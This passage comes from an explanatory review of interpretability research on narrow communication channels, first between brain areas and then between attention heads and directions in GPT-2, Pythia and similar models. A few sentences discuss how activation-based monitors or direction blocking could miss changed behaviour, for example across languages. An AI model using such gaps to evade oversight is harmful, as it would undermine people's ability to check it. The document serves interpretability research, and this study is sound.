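Larger models are built on similar assumptions. In *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, Clark and Beiran (2024) join regions with low-rank connections because experiments had reported communication subspaces. In *Cognitive network interactions through communication subspaces in large-scale models of the neocortex*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Froudist-Walsh and Wang model the whole cortex, assuming sparse connections that are partly low-rank and partly random. These models can show what narrow channels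 would make possible, but they are not further evidence that the brain's channels are narrow.

### When the measurement changes but the connections do not

Each of these experiments infers something about communication from how well one area's activity predicts another's. In *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, Gozel and Doiron (2024) tested that inference in a simulation where they knew all the connections. A sender network of spiking neurons projected to a receiver network, which did not project back. Both networks had excitatory and inhibitory neurons on a square grid, and with the standard settings, excitatory and inhibitory input balanced each other.

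Gozel and Doiron then upset the balance in one network at a time by making its inhibitory connections reach three times as far. Waves and patches of activity appeared without any outside cause. Those that arose in the sender spread to the receiver, and the average correlation between a sender neuron and a receiver neuron was 0.085. The average was 0.006 when they arose in the receiver, although the connections between the two networks were the same. Activity that a receiver generates for itself can hide the input it gets from the sender, either because the relation between the two becomes nonlinear or because the receiver's own activity becomes chaotic. So a weak linear relation between two brain areas is poor evidence that the connection between them is weak. If the relation changes with attention or over time, the change could also come from events within one area.

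In the simulation, the measured dimension also depended on how widely the sampled neurons were spread. Gozel and Doiron drew 50 neurons from discs of different sizes and calculated the participation ratio of their shared activity. In the standard network the ratio rose with the size of the disc, so activity in a small patch appeared lower-dimensional than activity in the same number of neurons spread widely. They chose not to assign the network a single dimension and compared only samples of the same kind. Electrode arrays cover a small part of a brain area, so figures such as 1.8 or 2.2 should also be compared only with figures from similar samples, not treated as the dimension of the whole area.

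Other doubts concern the number of neurons and the choice of stimuli. Thivierge and Pilzak applied their corrected measure to a V1–V2 session with 37 neurons from each area and found that more than half of V1's patterns were unread by V2. Their linear fits accounted for 96% of V2's activity, compared with the 15% that Semedo found on held-out data. But they smoothed the activity over 100 milliseconds and fitted each presentation separately. A grating lasts for only about 13 separate windows of that length, so weights on 37 neurons could match much of the activity by chance. Their explanation for the large unread share is more persuasive than their estimate of it. Simple images like gratings take only a few dimensions to encode, so V1 may have had little to send. In support, they note that the original communication subspace study needed more dimensions to relate V1 and V2 when the animals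 watched longer natural films.

Recordings have since become much larger. Omnicuris, a medical education site, describes a study in *Nature* that recorded more than 1,000 neurons at once along the route from the hippocampus to the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation. The researchers used a form of canonical correlation analysis that discounts activity explained by neighbouring regions, which removes one source of shared input, and still found low-dimensional pathways. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels in mice and decoded the animals' licking movements from more than 20 regions. Recordings this large make it possible to test whether the number of dimensions between two areas levels off as the sample grows. But they would still miss most of the neurons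 in each area, and discounting activity explained by recorded neighbours does not remove shared input from unrecorded regions.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so sampling is not a problem. They also know the weights, just as experimenters know the map they set in a brain–computer interface.

Shared input can make activity in two areas or layers correlate even when neither communicates with the other. Neighbouring layers of a transformer hold nearly the same residual stream, so activity in one predicts activity in the next very well, even along directions that no component between them reads. A regression of the kind used for V1 and V2 would mostly detect this copying. Separating it from communication between components requires intervening on the activity or examining the weights.

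In Barbosa and colleagues' model, the connections stay fixed while the gains determine what passes through them. An attention head likewise has fixed query, key and value maps, but the input determines how much the head draws from each token. The head's weights therefore show only what it could pass on, so finding out what it did pass on requires recording activations.

Brain areas are separate populations of neurons joined by sparse projections, so activity in V1 that never reaches V2 stays in V1 unless it goes to another target. Transformer components all share one stream, so what they write is not confined in this way. A standard transformer also has no counterpart to feedback from V2 to V1 within a single pass, because later layers cannot write to earlier ones.

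Motor preparation may have a closer parallel in language models. A model can store information at one token position in directions that have no effect on the next word but that attention heads use several words later. A test that measured only effects on the next word would classify those directions as unread, much as muscle recordings from the waiting period would miss the reach the monkey was preparing.

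## Channels between pairs of attention heads

Researchers can calculate a possible channel between two attention heads from the heads' weight matrices, instead of estimating it from recordings as they do for brain areas.

### What one head reads and writes

An attention head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) each reduce the residual stream's 768 dimensions to 64, and the output matrix, W_O, turns 64 numbers back into 768. To update a destination token d, the head computes a query from d and a key from each source token s that it can draw on. The dot product of the query and key is the attention score for that pair. The softmax function converts all the scores for d into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the sources' value vectors using these weights, passes the average through W_O and adds the result to the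 residual stream at d.

Leaving out biases and scaling, the scores and the output depend on just two products of these matrices:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(d) = sum over s of weight(d, s) × W_OV x_s, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

Elhage and colleagues treat an attention head as having two separate circuits. W_QK controls where the head attends, and W_OV controls what it copies. One could record the attention weights in one run of the model and hold them fixed in a second, so that only the copying could change.

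Both products pass through a stage of 64 numbers, so, like the separate maps, neither can have a rank above 64. Even before training, a channel between two heads has this same limit, about 8% of the stream's dimensions. The design therefore accounts for some of the narrowness, and the question is how much narrower the trained channel is than this limit.

### Three ways for one head to feed another

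A head's output can affect a later head through the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition. The first two change where the later head attends. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An early head can write at the position of "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". A later head that reads this through its keys, which Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, can attend from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and predict "Potter" again.

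Value composition changes what the later head copies, so the two heads work like a single head. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and the other attends to the previous clause, together they can fetch the subject of the previous clause.

To measure how well a writer's output matches what a reader takes in, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score:

score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

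W is the writing head's W_OV. R is the reading head's W_QKᵀ for query composition, W_QK for key composition and W_OV for value composition. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 when R maps everything the writing head can write to zero. When both matrices have rank 1, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the write direction and the read direction. For example, a head that writes along (1, 0, 0) and one that reads along (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score 0.6.

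In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues reported significant scores only for key composition, between one first-layer head and the induction heads in the second layer. They later corrected the figure behind this result because of a software bug. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found the composition score too noisy to use, because pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

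The score may miss a narrow channel because it averages over all pairs of directions. Wang, who applies the score to every pair of components in a model, shows that its square is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the writing head's directions and the reading head's. For randomly oriented heads in GPT-2 small, this average is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Suppose each head has 64 equally strong directions, and one of the writing head's directions matches one of the reading head's perfectly while the others lie at random angles. That single match among 4,096 pairs raises the score only to about 0.039.

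### Splitting heads into rank-one parts

Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's products using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ.

Each part of W_OV reads along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a strength, s, and writes along another direction, u. The read directions are at right angles to one another, as are the write directions, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. In the example above, the writer's matching part alone scores 0.125 against the whole reader, more than three times the chance level.

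They tried this on a circuit that earlier researchers had traced. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Three heads illustrate how it does so. In a head's name, such as 7.9, the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

- Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, detects that "John" has occurred before and writes this at the second "John".
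- Head 7.9, an inhibition head, reads the signal through its values and copies it to the final token, "to".
- Head 9.9, a mover head, reads it there through its queries. It then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary" to the output.

Heads 7.3, 8.6 and 8.10 are also inhibition heads. For value composition, two of head 3.0's 64 parts matched the inhibition heads far better than the others did. For query composition, one part of each inhibition head matched head 9.9 far better than the rest. In head 8.6, that part scored five standard deviations above the average.

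For key composition, Merullo and colleagues examined head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and the induction head 5.5, and found no part that stood out. This may be because the signal has to carry more information. One dimension is enough to indicate which of two names to avoid, but head 4.11 must pass on which of about 50,000 possible tokens came before. They did not test this explanation, and results from one pair of heads do not show that key channels are generally wide.

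#### What happens when the channel changes

Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score to measure how much these channels affect head 9.9. The score is the head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-matching part from one inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7% to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. Modest effects are expected when four heads send similar signals.

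Another experiment kept only one part of each inhibition head. Keeping the part that best matched head 9.9 gave an inhibition score of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping each head's strongest part instead gave only 0.04. The directions along which these heads write most strongly therefore had almost no influence on head 9.9, much as the largest fluctuations in V1 were poor predictors of V2. The one-dimensional channels carry much of the signal, but more than half of the effect disappeared when only the best-matching parts remained, so the other parts of these heads also contribute.

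To learn what the signal represents, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along the channel's write direction and varied its length and sign. For head 8.10, vectors pointing one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and those pointing the other way made it avoid the second. This happened whichever name was the right answer, so the channel carries a name's position in the text, not the name itself. Random heads, and parts of heads outside the channel, did not have this effect.

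Makelov and colleagues had warned that changing a subspace can alter a model's output by a route that the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the inhibition channel with values from nearly identical prompts. On average, this reduced the difference between the model's raw scores for the right name and the other name by 97.5%, but it made the model choose the other name only 35% of the time. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this task achieved 111.5% and 45.1%, so the channel found from the weights had a fairly similar effect.

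The result also held in a second small model, Pythia-160M, where inhibition head 6.6 affects mover head 9.5 mainly through one part.

### Recalling an item from a list

Merullo and colleagues next asked whether the same channel could explain a weakness of GPT-2 small. They wrote prompts in which the first sentence lists objects to buy, and the second repeats all but one in a different order and then breaks off. The model has to supply the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model tended to choose the last object whether or not it was right.

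With three or more objects, changing one part of one inhibition head could push head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object, but changing one part in each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 could direct it to any object in a short list. Merullo and colleagues tried 21 settings for each of the three parts, or 9,261 combinations. The resulting three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The regions shrank as the lists grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

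They then set the three parts to values from the region for the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three objects, and to about 51% on lists of eight, which is roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. They had to know where the answer was in the list to choose the values, so this repair would not work in ordinary use. But it does show that the channel influences which item the model recalls, and that the model uses the channel less well than it could.

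The crowding of the regions suggests that a narrow channel can limit a model's abilities. This limit may not apply to larger models. Pythia-6.9B performed well on lists of up to about ten objects, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether larger models use the same mechanism.

### Signals on particular inputs

A strong match between weights does not show when a model uses a connection. Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for other parts that match head 9.9's queries, and found the best match in head 8.3. Yet deleting that part changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems instead to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to the noun when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it did not. Adding a vector along the part's write direction raised head 9.9's attention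 to the same word by only a small amount, from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked instead at which directions a head uses on a given input. Splitting W_QK into rank-one parts turns each attention score into a sum of 64 terms:

score(d, s) = sum over k of s_k × (x_d · u_k) × (v_k · x_s).

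A term is large only when the destination and the source both have a strong component along the matching directions. Franco and Crovella treated as noise the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less. For example, if the terms were 6, 4, 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.9, the first two would be signal and the other four noise. On 256 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, this usually left 20 or fewer signal terms, often only two or three. The rule itself helps keep the number low because it lets small positive terms cancel negative ones. Which terms mattered also depended on the input, which a score based on weights alone cannot show.

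Once the directions are known, one can ask which earlier components wrote along them. Franco and Crovella (2025) formulate this as a search problem in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. They report that the search consistently finds small subspaces and that removing the signals in them affects the model's performance. They also trace the signals that make heads attend to a default token when those heads have nothing useful to copy.

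Their method replaced softmax with a linear approximation, so it included components that made no real difference. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the actual attention weights instead. They treat each pair of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal and rank the candidates by estimated effect. They then remove the top candidates one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the new method reduced the average number of connections in a traced circuit from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google.

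Most of the signals used a single direction, which supports Merullo and colleagues' finding without relying on a circuit known in advance. But the method stops once the attention weight is low enough, so it measures how few directions are needed to break a connection, and the intact signal may use more. Removing selected signals often had a measurable effect on the task while barely changing the residual stream, with a cosine similarity close to 0.99 between the stream before and after. A monitor that compared whole activations could therefore easily miss a change that alters where a head attends.

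The method also traces signals that arrive through keys, where Merullo and colleagues had found no narrow channel. The two results are compatible if a key channel uses few directions on each prompt and those directions change from prompt to prompt. The channel from V1 to V2 was somewhat similar, in that it was wider across all the gratings together than for a single grating.

#### The same heads with different signals

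Franco and colleagues found that signals between the same heads can differ from prompt to prompt. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right answer is the first name, this signal doesn't help, and head 9.9 receives signals that reflect the sentence's structure more generally.

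The combined signals that reached head 9.9's queries in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative). Franco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of two different mechanisms. But Merullo and colleagues had found that opposite directions along a single line select the first or the second name, which could explain part of the difference.

In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads but often different signals. Knowing which heads interact is therefore not enough for oversight. Blocking a direction found with English prompts might leave the same behaviour intact in French.

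The signals are harder to interpret than to find. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. The description passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so it is unclear how many signals in a current model would pass.

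The traces also stop at MLPs. The method can identify an MLP that wrote a signal but not the earlier components that caused the MLP to write it. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the traces may not reach the origin of many signals.

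## Mapping every channel in a transformer from its weights

The methods described so far start from a known circuit or a particular prompt. Wang instead uses the weights to score every pair of components that could communicate directly, including the MLP neurons that traces of attention signals leave out. This could reveal channels that nobody had thought to look for. Calculating the scores on one consumer graphics card takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

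### One score for every kind of component

Wang's coupling coefficient, C, extends the composition score ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖) to all components, so W can describe what any component writes and R what any component reads. The writers include the token embedding and GPT-2's positional embedding, which adds a vector for each position in the text. The readers include the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. For two neurons, C is again an absolute cosine, because each has a single direction.

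For larger components, the weighted average of squared cosines is

C² = sum over k and l of p_k × q_l × cos²θ_kl.

Here p_k is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies along its k-th direction, q_l is the same share for the writer's l-th direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two. Suppose a reader has 80% of its squared strength along one direction and 20% along another. If a writer has a single direction and it matches the stronger one, C² is 0.8 and C is 0.89. If it matches the weaker one, C² is 0.2 and C is 0.45.

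The coefficient measures how selectively two components match, not how much could pass between them. Two heads that use the same 64 directions equally strongly are perfectly matched, but C is only 0.125 because each direction matches one of the other head's directions and is at right angles to the other 63. A writer and a reader that both used all 768 directions of GPT-2 small's stream equally would score 0.036, even though the reader would receive everything the writer wrote.

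That is also the chance level. The squared cosines between any direction and 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction's squared cosine with each axis averages 1/768. If one component's directions are rotated at random relative to the other's, C² therefore also averages 1/768, whatever their strengths. For a stream with d dimensions the average is 1/d, which gives a coupling of about √(1/4,096) ≈ 0.016 for Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

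Wang also derives how much C² varies between random orientations and expresses each score as z, the number of standard deviations from chance. Wang calls pairs of heads with a z of at least 2 "super-coupled" and those with a z of −2 or lower "avoidant". An avoidant pair's directions are closer to perpendicular than expected by chance.

### A census of seven models

Wang scored the connections in three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, and GPT-Neo-125M. In each model, 70% to 89% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over connections through keys, queries and values. The table gives the percentages of super-coupled and avoidant pairs for some of the models.

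| Model | Keys: coupled / avoidant | Queries: coupled / avoidant | Values: coupled / avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, before training | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

These results are strong evidence that training arranges the heads' directions, but most of the individual effects are small. Randomly oriented pairs of 64-dimensional heads all score nearly the same, so a slight departure from chance can be many standard deviations. Heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small have a z of 15.7, close to the median for super-coupled pairs in that model. A pair with the same strengths but no overlap would have a z of −36, so the squared coupling of the trained pair is only about 1.4 times the chance level. A pair that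 just passed the threshold would be about 6% above chance. Avoidance is also partial. The median z for avoidant value connections in GPT-2 small is −10, which, with the same spread, means a squared coupling about 28% below chance, so the reading head still takes in some of what the writing head produces.

Super-coupling appeared before avoidance during training. At step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 61% of key connections and 73% of query connections were super-coupled, and none of either type were avoidant. The avoidant share of key connections rose to 17% by step 4,000 and 27% by the end. Among value connections, it rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order. Avoidance might reduce interference between heads that have nothing useful to exchange, but Wang leaves open why it is so common in value connections.

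Most neuron pairs in GPT-2 small are about as closely aligned as chance predicts, but a small number are much more closely aligned. Among the 623 million possible pairs, chance predicts about 14 with an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more, but Wang found 140,927. In 2,066 pairs, the cosine was at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that the model uses these connections, although two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same input.

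### A community of heads that supports copying

Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head connections are super-coupled, too many for a useful map. Wang therefore compared each connection's score with the scores of others of the same type that span the same number of layers, and kept the 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections that stood out. A standard algorithm then grouped the heads into communities that have more internal links than chance would predict.

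Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One contains 30 heads, including all five that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour. The previous-token head 4.11 is the writer most strongly coupled to the keys of each of the five, as the standard account of induction predicts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this part of the account, finding that heads with the induction attention pattern are more strongly coupled through their keys to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers are.

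To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The loss on each token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so each extra nat divides that probability by about 2.7. GPT-2 small's average loss was 12.6 nats on the first block, which it could not predict, and 0.2 nats on the copy, equivalent to a probability of about 0.8 per token. The 12.4-nat difference measures how much the model gains by copying.

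Wang then fixed the output of chosen heads at their averages, so that they no longer carried any information about the input.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Share of copying gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 nats |
| Head 4.11 alone | 1.9% | 0.03 nats |
| Other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% | 0.21 nats |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 0.31 nats |
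| Whole community | 94.7% | 0.51 nats |

Ablating random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. Ablating head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together removed far more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that some heads can compensate for the loss of others. Identifying the heads that visibly perform a behaviour may therefore not be enough to block it. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five clearest induction heads removed 4.7% of the copying gain, while ablating the whole community removed 93.4%.

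The results from other models are less clear. In GPT-2 large, the community had 184 of the 720 heads, and ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, it had 443 of the 1,024 heads, which is too many to call it narrow. Ablating the Pythia community removed 97.1% of the copying gain, compared with 2.9% for a random set of the same size from outside it. A set matched by layer removed 90.5%, but half of that set came from the community itself because some layers had too few other heads. In GPT-Neo, random sets from outside the community removed 63.5% of the gain. The evidence for a distinct copying community is therefore strongest in the two smaller GPT-2 models.

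Wang also ranked neurons by their coupling to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 in GPT-2 small removed less than 1% of the copying gain. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, while ablating matched random neurons removed 0.1%. The weight-based ranking therefore identified neurons that matter for copying, but their contribution is spread over hundreds of them.

### Deleting two directions from the stream

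Wang next looked for directions that many components use, in order to delete them from the whole stream. A direction's squared coupling to a matrix is the share of the matrix's squared strength that lies along that direction. Wang summed the squared couplings over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, the embeddings and the unembedding, giving each matrix equal weight. Wang then picked ten directions one at a time, each with the largest total among those at right angles to all the earlier picks.

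Copying depends on where a token last appeared, so Wang chose the two of these ten directions that were most specific to position. Wang measured specificity by dividing each direction's squared coupling to positional information by its squared coupling to the token embedding. For GPT-2, the positional information came from the model's positional embedding matrix. Pythia has no such matrix, so Wang ran random tokens through the model and averaged the middle-layer activations at each position. The choice of directions in Pythia therefore relied on activations as well as weights. The choice mattered, because deleting the two directions with the largest totals from Pythia-160M removed only 46% of the copying gain.

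If the columns of V are the two chosen directions, at right angles and with length 1, the deletion replaces each activation x with

x − V Vᵀ x.

Wang applied this at the input to every layer and again before the unembedding, so no component could use the two directions to pass any information to a later layer.

The comparisons used other ways of choosing two directions. Activation PCA takes the two directions along which middle-layer activations vary most on ordinary text. Outlier dimensions are the two individual units with the largest typical values. Positional PCA takes the two main directions of the positional information. Each cell below gives the share of the copying gain removed, then the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

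| Model | Wang's directions | Positional PCA | Outlier dimensions | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 31.3% / 0.4 | 57.5% / 4.2 | 87.4% / 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 71.2% / 5.1 | 88.5% / 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 2.0% / 0.0 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 86.6% / 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 32.1% / 4.2 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 87.9% / 6.5 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 78.0% / 7.2 |
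| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 68.1% / 9.3 | 36.5% / 8.4 | 84.5% / 8.2 |

The negative figure means the copying gain grew. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain and raised the loss by no more than 0.2 nats. Wang left out GPT-Neo because random deletions in that model removed 60% to 98% of the gain.

#### How selective the deletion was

Wang's directions removed 82% to 96% of the copying gain in all six models, but they also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. A rise of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the right next token by 3.7, and a rise of 8 divides it by almost 3,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model that started at 2.5 nats would do worse than that after a rise of 8.6.

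The results from the three Pythia models are therefore poor evidence for a channel specific to copying. A model that can barely predict ordinary text has probably lost many abilities, and Wang measured only copying. The two deleted directions make up 0.05% of Pythia-6.9B's stream, but most of the model's predictive ability depends on them or on signals that pass through them.

General damage explains only part of the loss of copying. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the outlier dimensions harmed ordinary prediction nearly as much as deleting Wang's directions, but it removed only 36.5% of the copying gain, so copying there depends more on Wang's directions. But this advantage does not hold in every comparison. In Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA removed slightly more of the gain than Wang's directions did, with considerably less damage.

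The GPT-2 models give better evidence of selectivity. In all three, deleting Wang's directions removed about as much of the copying gain as deleting those found by activation PCA, but did less than half the damage to ordinary prediction. In GPT-2 large, the loss on the first block of random tokens stayed at 12.5 nats while the loss on the copy rose from 0.3 to 10.3, so the model had largely stopped copying. Still, ablating the 30-head community in GPT-2 small removed slightly more of the copying gain than deleting the two directions, and did a third of the damage to prediction on ordinary text. Ablating many components can therefore be more selective than deleting a few directions that they all share.

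Some of the damage may come from massive activations, unusually large values that early MLPs write at a few token positions and that have little to do with copying. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2, 93% in Pythia-160M and 96% in Pythia-6.9B, which they attribute to these activations. Heads use the large values to create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention even when they hold little relevant information. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), removing the first MLP's output at the first token of LLaMA3 8B eliminated both the massive activations and the sinks.

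Deleting a direction that overlaps strongly with massive activations could therefore disturb attention throughout a model. In Pythia-6.9B, the closest match between Wang's plane and the activation PCA plane has a cosine of 0.83, so the deletion may have had this effect. In Pythia-2.8B, where ordinary prediction was damaged most, the closest match is only 0.26. Massive activations therefore explain the damage only partly at best, and Wang did not test them directly.

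### From possible connections to actual signals

The coupling coefficient gives more weight to the directions in which a component reads or writes strongly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that this can hide overlap between two heads that lies mostly in their weaker directions. Merullo and colleagues found such a case, in which the strongest directions of the inhibition heads had almost no influence on the mover head.

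The projection kernel measures how much two heads' subspaces overlap, regardless of strength. It takes the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the paired directions. If two subspaces share exactly five directions and are otherwise at right angles, the result is 5. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream score about 5.3 on average (64²/768).

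Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each measure identified heads with known roles in the indirect-object task. They ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and scored the rankings, with 1 meaning that every head with a known role ranked above all the others. In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score reached 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, since 36 of the 144 heads had known roles. The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

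In this comparison, ignoring strength worked better for recovering this particular circuit. Strength may still matter, because a head may read some of its 64 directions so weakly that nothing along them affects its output. Yamagiwa and colleagues also left out MLPs and missed some known connections, including those from the duplicate-token heads to the keys of the inhibition heads. Many recent models share key and value matrices between heads, which makes separate scores for each head less informative.

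Both measures describe what a model's weights allow it to transmit, not what it transmits on a given input. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the composition score in effect treats all input directions as equally common, whereas real activations are spread very unevenly across them. So a writer and reader might match perfectly along a direction that the writer's input almost never activates.

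*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example of a strong connection that only does harm. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and calculated the direct connections between its tokens, learned features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the outputs raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They attribute such connections to interference, which arises because the model has to fit far more connections than the stream has dimensions.

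They also estimated how much each connection changed the model's predictions on real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, while choosing which to remove by weight size worked much worse. The connections with the largest effects overwhelmingly improved the predictions. These results concern tokens and features in a tiny model, so they do not show what share of Wang's head connections is unused. But they do mean an overseer needs to test a strong connection in the weights on real inputs before treating it as a working channel. Franco and Crovella's search for the signals behind a head's attention is one such test.

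Weak coupling doesn't prove safety either. A score of exactly zero rules out direct linear transmission, but two components can score near chance and still have one well-matched direction among 64. Even when they share no directions, a third component between them can relay information by reading from the first and writing along a direction that the second reads.

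## How many dimensions a whole layer passes on

Wang's map of GPT-2 small contains 1,051 connections between attention heads. Even if each connection used a single direction, together they could occupy anything from one dimension of the residual stream to all 768, depending on how much the directions overlap. Narrow channels between pairs of components are therefore weak evidence that a whole layer passes on only a few dimensions.

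Superposition makes counting harder still. A 768-dimensional stream can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can store more features than it has dimensions. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that this works best for features that exclude one another, such as the different possible identities of the previous token.

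A toy network was trained to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and then recover them. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network represented each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, with the two subspaces at right angles, and lost only about 6% of the variance. It therefore stored 40 features in ten dimensions, with at most two active at once, so its width could be taken as 40, ten or two.

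Researchers have measured how many dimensions real layers pass on by looking at how activations vary, how much of the activations can be removed before later computation suffers, and how well a model learns when its layers can exchange only a few dimensions.

### How activations vary

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* measures variation with an effective rank based on entropy. Singular value decomposition of a table of activations gives a singular value σ for each direction, which measures how widely the activations spread along it. Dividing each value by their total gives shares p, and

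effective rank = exp(−sum over k of p_k × ln p_k).

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, while three values of 10, 1 and 0.1 give 1.4. The threshold-based definition in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* would give 1 for those three values, so effective ranks are comparable only if they use the same definition.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports an effective rank of about 60% of the full width for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared across layers, data sets and several model families. Much of it comes from the output matrix W_O, which further compresses the heads' combined output before that output is added to the residual stream.

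Other measurements make the stream look much narrower. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with streams of about 5,000 dimensions. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) examined a 150-million-parameter model at seven points between its layers. After they subtracted each token's embedding, about 250 of the 1,024 directions held at least 99% of the total squared strength.

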